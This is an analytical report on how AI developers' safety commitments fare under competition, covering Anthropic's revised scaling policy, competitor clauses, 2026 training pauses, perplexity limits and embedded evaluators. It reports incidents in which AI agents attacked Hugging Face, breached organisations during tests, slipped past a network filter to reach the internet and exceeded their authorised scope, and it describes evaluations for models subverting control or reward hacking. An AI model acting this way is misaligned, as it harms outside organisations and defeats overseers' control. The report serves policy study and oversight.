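The labs in this example make both increases by taking computing power away from customers. The model leaves out sales revenue, so the labs lose nothing by doing this. A real company would lose income and might hesitate, so the model probably exaggerates how strongly developers would respond. Gan also takes the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusts the strength of the competition until the labs devote half their computing power to research. The size of the effects is therefore largely assumed, and Gan calls the numbers illustrative. A common limit on research lowers the risk by 69 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, but by 21 points if it is 25%.

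The newer models also differ on how much one company can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. Gan agrees only in part. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs almost stops its capabilities research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three followed the same rule, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab alone achieves about a quarter of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

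How rivals respond when one lab takes a smaller step depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. They slow down when the prize is very large because the restrained lab is less of a threat to their chance of winning.

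## Whether safety commitments hold when rivals do not match them

In some of the newer race models, rivals slow down if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more carefully. Anthropic made the best-known attempt at such a commitment in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models and training runs anyway, often because something had already gone wrong.

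### How the promise to pause changed

The 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards it required. If Anthropic couldn't put a level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level, it would pause development and deployment. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

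The policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund show how the clause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing ahead so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer on course to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the US government to regulate the danger.

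Many people seem to have missed the wider clause. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic lists the most notable changes of 2024 without mentioning the clause, and says the 2024 version maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy before it dropped its commitment to pause. In 2024 it doubled the time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model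 it applied that standard to.

Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the May change. It was concerned about the danger from many people getting round a model's safeguards, and theft by a few employees would add little to that. It also tightened parts of the policy, for example by adding a threshold in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research. But it is hard to be reassured by the standard when Anthropic relaxed it a week before having to meet it.

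Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a powerful state, could steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises to work hard on security rather than to meet this standard. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings.

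Anthropic did keep the safeguards it already had. It made its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with biological weapons, an unconditional commitment. It therefore kept the part of its original promise that it could manage and withdrew the more demanding part before it came due. The clearest example of what it withdrew is Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND, which would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now lists that level only as a recommendation for the industry.

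### What Anthropic promises about its competitors

Anthropic set out its remaining promises to delay in Appendix A of the policy. All of them depend on what its rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
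| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety for its own highly capable models, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

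Anthropic's commitments don't cover the most likely situation. Several developers are now within months of each other, and some are more careful than others. If they all reached this level of capability together, Anthropic would have no lead that gave it time to pause, and one careless competitor would release it from its promise to match the careful ones. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it hasn't promised to.

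The promise about having a lead still has some value. It is the nearest thing to a written version of the plan that critics attribute to Anthropic, which is to get ahead and then use the lead for safety. How long it would make Anthropic delay depends on what the company considers a significant lead, which it doesn't define. A two-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, like the one GPT-6 Astra had in September, lasts about 52 days. If Anthropic considered any lead over a month significant, a lead of that size would require a delay of about three weeks.

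Anthropic also has to decide when a model counts as highly capable, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if the rate of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress from 14 index points a year to seven, but AI systems doing research kept it at 14. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without them, but Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

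Anthropic's reason is that progress might well continue at a steady pace in such a case. But the choice could matter soon, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Under Anthropic's current definition, such a finding alone doesn't mean the threshold has been crossed.

Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it admits in Appendix A will often be the case. Under the old policy, it should then have kept its strong safeguards, but under the new one it can go ahead without them.

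### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said its biggest change was the move away from implied promises to pause. His main argument was that a lone pause would achieve little, because the danger is a collective action problem. Laws could solve it by binding everyone, but Karnofsky wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". He also described how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and claimed that Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, isn't currently possible. A company that had promised not to continue without an impossible safeguard would have to stop indefinitely.

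He also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to do it. The evidence is often ambiguous, and people under pressure could easily have persuaded themselves that a model fell just short. Anthropic hopes to be more candid now that candour has less serious consequences. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must say if it thinks its models pose a high risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

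This is a good argument, but it doesn't require giving up the pause altogether, and the bad incentive remains. Anthropic still judges for itself whether a model is highly capable, and both its promises to delay and its guarantee of an outside review when it withholds important parts of a Risk Report depend on that judgment.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was the best option. They value the Risk Reports partly because these cover models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't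 released.

Anthropic could also have paused briefly to see whether anyone followed, like the pause Irving proposes. Williams and Freund give the best reason for doing so. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have led governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic concluded in it that the danger was unacceptable and then released the model anyway.

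They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress towards them and decides what to leave out of the public reports. They say it could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals, and that it should be lobbying harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem. They worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding new reports to compensate.

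The angriest complaint is that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. Williams and Freund say many people took it that way despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The changelog supports the complaint, since Anthropic restated the promise there without the escape clause. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's reasons for the change and had doubted that it would ever pause. But even a promise that never has to be kept can affect other people's decisions, and some may have joined the company or defended it partly because they believed it would pause.

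### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made allowances for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a "Critical" model, which could open up new routes, it also requires safeguards during development. The April 2025 update lets OpenAI relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

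That last condition makes OpenAI's clause safer than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which had no such minimum. If every developer had OpenAI's clause and kept to it, none could be the first to relax its standards, so only a developer outside the arrangement could cause standards to fall. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Google DeepMind was blunter in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic moved partway towards this position a year later, but made more detailed promises of its own.

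### What developers held back in 2026

If safety promises fail whenever rivals don't match them, developers should have held back very little in 2026. They actually held back quite a lot:

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Its strong hacking abilities |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
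| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Most training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had got round a network filter |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
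| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident |

Each company acted without any promise from its rivals to do the same. Three of the six cases followed an incident involving the company's own models.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the training that OpenAI then put on hold. Reuters had reported in August that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and that the company had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. OpenAI's framework called for this, since a Critical model needs safeguards during development. But the attack alone gave OpenAI enough reason to tighten its controls, so it is hard to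 say how much the framework contributed.

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

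In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they don't give a figure. On 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which was immediately one of the two best models in the world. OpenAI probably lost several weeks of progress and some sales because of the pause, but not its place at the frontier.

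Anthropic's pause in August also followed an embarrassing disclosure at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it hadn't set up properly. A month later, the company said it had suspended the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks.

Pauses like these are reassuring evidence of how companies respond to accidents, but weaker evidence of what a company will do when its own tests show signs of danger and nothing has happened yet. A developer whose agents have just attacked another business risks lawsuits, investigations and more attacks if it carries on, largely regardless of what its rivals do. The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model. But a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to withhold it.

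### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model until January, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is the best evidence that a developer may hold back without being forced to. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that neither a security incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is holding back general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

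Tech Trenches doubts the delay because outsiders can't check the original schedule, but it also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did move the date.

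The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before presenting it as an example to others. Investors seem not to have minded the delay. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors is a smaller sacrifice. The company can still use the model for safety research during the wait, and it decides what counts as safety research. Staff can also keep using the old model, so the progress lost depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back a little over two days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants Congress to impose would set it back 10 to 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the 14-day wait would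 set it back seven days and the longer waits 30 to 45.

The rule therefore requires little sacrifice now and would require more as recursive self-improvement got closer. This fits Amodei's comparison of a waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. It also means Anthropic hasn't yet faced the situation in which the rule would be hard to keep.

### Whether rivals followed

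Amodei called for a general slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might take over many computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Anthropic's six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of that extra year or two.

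The rest of Amodei's plan would depend on others, who have so far offered mostly statements and promises. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

Google kept releasing frontier models, with four in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of an article hostile to Amodei. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on one index of programming agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

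The dates don't quite support the conclusion that Google took advantage of its rivals' restraint. Anthropic's delay was only a line in a prospectus until 30 November, and Google had released all four models by then. Google did know about OpenAI's September pause, but it must have begun training at least some of these models earlier. Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google didn't respond to OpenAI's pause by holding back finished models, but the releases don't show whether it sped up or slowed down the training of its next ones, which matters more.

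Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A developer in that position can't reward careful rivals because it can't tell which ones they are.

### Agreement or law

Amodei and Altman published their proposals within hours of each other on 30 November. The proposals differ mainly in who would set the limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants the labs to agree on them among themselves, while Amodei wants a law.

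In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes that companies assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model and could block its training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would face limits on recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the rules. thezvi agrees on both points, but worries that a determined company could write risk assessments that satisfy the law but mean little.

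This plan would address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause, since a law would bind its American rivals too. But it relies heavily on the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that leading companies, which have many lawyers, would end up writing the rules. This is a real danger with any regulation of a few rich firms, though Amodei's rules would fall mainly on companies like his own.

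OpenAI's plan could start sooner. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing. But Diario TI notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without these details, the agreement would be open to the same collective action problem that undid Anthropic's pause.

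Both companies also oppose full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, for now. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company. OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These statements would be more useful if the companies had said how they would tell when they had reached that point, since AI already does much of the work at both and automation tends to be gradual.

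Any lasting limit on AI development would have to include China. In June, Anthropic called for a global way to slow or pause development and cited the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reported. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI developers would first have to agree on what to count.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's candidate measure is perplexity, another way of expressing the losses it disclosed on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki gave the company's perplexity figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. He thinks publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

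The calculation is simple. A model reads a text it hasn't seen in training and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ

A perfect predictor would score 0. Assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, *e* raised to minus this figure gives the probability the model typically assigns to the right token:

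| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | More transformative abilities, which he can't yet identify |

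Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which prediction score. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that alignment research probably won't keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, perhaps a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He doesn't name a score, but his figures suggest a first limit near 0.70.

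The biggest weakness is that perplexity captures only part of a model's ability. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning at length before answering makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement not to go much below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly every OpenAI model up to late 2025. A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage labs to put more effort into the kinds of training that perplexity doesn't measure. This is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine it with other tests.

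Comparing labs is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model scores 0.80 on tokens that average four characters, and another's scores 0.90 on tokens that average five, where lower is better. The second model looks worse, but it predicts better per character, scoring 0.18 against 0.20. Measuring per character would solve this problem but not the problem of which text to use, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code unusually well. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. An independent body could keep a secret collection of texts and test every lab's models on it, if the labs agreed to give it access.

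A fixed limit also becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Developers could therefore agree on a limit of 0.69 without knowing how much improvement it represents. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same step would remove only 15%.

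Despite these faults, the proposal has advantages over a limit on computing power, which labs can get round by using their chips more efficiently. An employee of METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity might not be exactly the right measure for pacing but was much better than computing power alone. Publishing the figures also gave OpenAI's rivals something they could copy immediately. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) noted that Reuters's report on the proposal mentioned no responses from other labs. Amodei welcomed the measure on 30 November as a step towards a common yardstick. OpenAI has not yet said whether it would stop at the first limit if Google went past it.

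## Whether rivals copy good practice, and how far developers still differ

Dario Amodei thinks competition can make AI companies safer as well as faster. In what he calls the race to the top, one developer adopts a good practice and the others come under pressure to adopt it too. If he is right, a careful developer can lower the risk from models it didn't build, without waiting for an agreement or a law. Two of Anthropic's practices have enough of a public record to test the idea. In 2023 Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and in September 2026 it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff.

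### How the pressure is supposed to work

Part of the pressure on rivals comes from recruits. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have given this reason. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

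Law can spread good practice more forcefully. Once one company has shown that a practice is workable, legislators can require it, and other companies will find it hard to claim it can't be done.

Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be much more interested in a practice without adopting it. thezvi calls the recruiting story "a cool dynamic" but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care.

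Rivals will probably also copy practices most when they are cheap and visible from outside. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival loses 20 researchers a year to Anthropic, that a quarter of them would have joined the rival if it had copied some practice, and that each is worth $5 million to it. Copying the practice is then worth $25 million a year. That would cover the cost of a published policy and a team to maintain it, but probably not of a six-week delay to a frontier model. Recruits also have to judge a company from outside, so a rival may win them back with a weaker version of the practice that looks the same.

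### Safety frameworks

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. They say these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, though Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it.

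METR compared all 12 frameworks in December 2025 and looked for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
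| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing thorough enough not to underestimate a model | 7 |

This roughly fits the prediction about cost. Every company promises to update its framework, which costs almost nothing, but a third set no conditions for halting development. Nearly all companies protect their model weights, although this is expensive, but they have their own reasons to stop thieves from taking their most valuable asset.

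Frameworks that share an element can differ a lot in what they require. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" the thresholds and procedures in its framework. Meta based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might fall below them if people could already do the same harm by other means. Cohere, a Canadian developer, focused on dangers such as malware and discrimination rather than mass death. Only six of the 12 frameworks covered AI that automates AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic.

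Some of the substance did spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for biological weapons based on whether a model gives significant help to someone with only a basic scientific or technical education. They may have copied one another or consulted the same experts.

Other companies did not copy the most demanding promise. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five companies' frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for a series published by MIRI, found that no other company had included this commitment, and by then Anthropic had removed it from its own framework.

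Developers may have copied exceptions to each other's safety promises as well as the promises themselves. Within six months of Anthropic widening its escape clause, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both made allowances for careless rivals, though the order of events doesn't prove that either copied Anthropic.

Public commitments to governments explain much of the timing, and for most of the 12 companies they explain it better than anything a recruit might have said. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of a summit in Paris that the companies had accepted as their deadline. But a promise to governments wasn't always enough, since at least eight of the 20 companies had still published nothing by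 December 2025.

Companies adopted the earliest frameworks before the law required them, but the law now gives companies a reason to keep them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic and METR seem to have shown that frameworks were possible, and governments then did most to spread them. Amodei could fairly count this as a success, since changing the law was always part of his plan.

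A law can also leave companies with two standards. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company can submit one document for the law and another "for real". A company may sensibly do this to avoid making its most ambitious goals legally binding, but its rivals then have to match only the legal document.

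Anthropic's Risk Reports may be starting to spread in the same way. When Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. By the end of November, thezvi was praising risk reports from OpenAI and sometimes Google. He found that they often contained details that were embarrassing for the companies, very alarming, or both. Again, SB 53 could explain this instead, because it requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

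### Embedded evaluators

The promise of embedded evaluators is a cleaner test of whether rivals copy good practice, because Altman matched it on 12 September, the same day Amodei made it. Amodei promised to let in a team that would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

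It took longer to agree on what the evaluators could see and publish. Both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

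Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, 33 days after Amodei's promise. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it aims to close the gap between what it understands about its own systems and what evaluators understand. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators, who would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

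OpenAI followed on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff with office space and company hardware | Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has a six-week pilot |
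| Access | About the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as training data, source code and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack, and free contact with most staff |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact narrowly defined information but can't veto findings, and METR can challenge redactions in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but can't redact Apollo's findings for being unfavourable |

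The outside evaluators' work at OpenAI is useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions to investigate: whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they try when staff use them internally, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

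Employees can usually talk to their colleagues, but if a staff member OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

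These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but they make it risky for a worried employee to approach an assessor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because staff can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

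Another critic is Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He may be angry with OpenAI, but few people know better what an outside investigator needs, because he had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

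The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion more calmly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He is least impressed by the agreement with Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thinks it looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down.

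Anthropic has come closer to what it promised, but its terms have limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in the assessment, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a fair reason for a company that worries about the race, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

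Even so, the assessment is a good argument for embedded evaluators. METR found that AI was nearly doubling Anthropic's speed, which was awkward for a company asking everyone to slow down, and the public learned this from someone other than Anthropic.

Politics explains some of OpenAI's behaviour. When OpenAI announced the four assessors, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord but, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. However, Altman had made his promise 17 days before the accord, in reply to Amodei, when the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure. Most likely, Anthropic's example led Altman to make the promise, and the accord determined how far OpenAI has kept it so far.

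AI companies choose their own evaluators and can end the arrangement, and experts told Reuters that this made them doubt the evaluators' independence. Bank supervisors don't depend on a bank's goodwill in this way, because the law gives them access. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may eventually be able to compare them on the same terms, but it also has to maintain good relations with two powerful companies.

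### Whether the standard is high enough

A race to the top does little good if even the best developers' standards are too low. Collman and his co-authors argue that this is a problem with all five frameworks they reviewed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the companies said how much risk they would accept after taking precautions, or how they would quantify it. NASA, by comparison, frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

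They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A developer should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for those it can't detect. They think the frameworks attempt the first task, do worse at the second and largely ignore the third. A company that tests for hacking and biological weapons may be well prepared for both and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. A test also shows only the minimum a model can do, since someone else may later find ways to get more out of it.

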